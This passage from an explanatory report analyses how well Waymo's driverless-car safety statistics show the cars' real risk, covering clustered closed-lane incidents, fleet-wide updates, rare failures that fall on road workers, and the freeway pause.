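Clusters also make incident counts harder to interpret. Seven cars entering the same closure provide less evidence about how the software handles closures in general than seven cars each entering a different one. Similarly, 25 benchmark items from one template provide less information than 25 independent items.

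Shared software also lets a company update a whole fleet quickly. Waymo updated all its driverless cars within two weeks in June, and nobody can retrain every taxi driver that fast. But if an update is incomplete, every car has the remaining flaw. The school-bus problem may be an example. In November 2026, regulators began examining whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the violations under review had happened after the company said it had installed the fix (Claims Journal).

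### Low average harm and rare failures

Waymo and its defenders can correctly reply that a car may be safer than a human driver on average and still make mistakes that few people would make. The recalls do not contradict the injury comparison. None of the reported closed-lane incidents in the autumn injured anyone, so they would not have added to Waymo's count of injury crashes.

Even if such incidents caused injuries, they might hardly change the average injury rate. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and driverless cars have 0.72, which is 82% fewer. Suppose also that a new flaw sends a driverless car into a closed lane once every million miles, and 1 in 100 of these incidents injures a road worker. The driverless cars' injury rate would rise from 0.72 to 0.73, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81.75%.

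The average matters a lot in deciding whether driverless cars should replace human drivers, because a ban that sent passengers back to human drivers could cause more injuries than the closed-lane flaw does. The recall figures don't show how often people drive into closed lanes, so it is unclear how much worse the cars are at this than people.

But the average does not show who is injured. In the example, the extra injuries all fall on road workers, who may benefit little from safer taxis. California's regulator was concerned about this group when it cited the workers, vehicles and equipment in construction zones. Measuring the risk to road workers, the worst-served group, would mean comparing their injury rate near driverless cars with their rate near human drivers.

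A good average also gives little information about how severe a single failure could be. A car that enters an empty closed lane and one that enters a lane full of workers may have made the same mistake. The 11 autumn incidents without a collision are too few to rule out a serious outcome. If they were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a collision would be 24% per incident. Some happened at the same closure, so the limit is less certain.

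### Conditions missing from the record

Waymo decides where and when its cars drive. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that, before the November pause, the company allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. A low crash rate across all areas is therefore mostly evidence about the roads and weather where Waymo was willing to operate.

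Removing the cars from a dangerous setting protects people, but it also stops Waymo from collecting evidence there. While the freeway pause lasts, Waymo will have no closed-lane incidents on driverless freeway trips, even if its software has not improved. Its overall record could look better just because it has stopped doing a difficult kind of driving.

The company can test its next remedy in simulations, on closed tracks and on trips with a human driver ready to take over. Those tests could find more flaws before passengers return to the freeways. But the engineers would still have to choose which closures to include, and the April, May and November incidents show only the arrangements that have already caused trouble.
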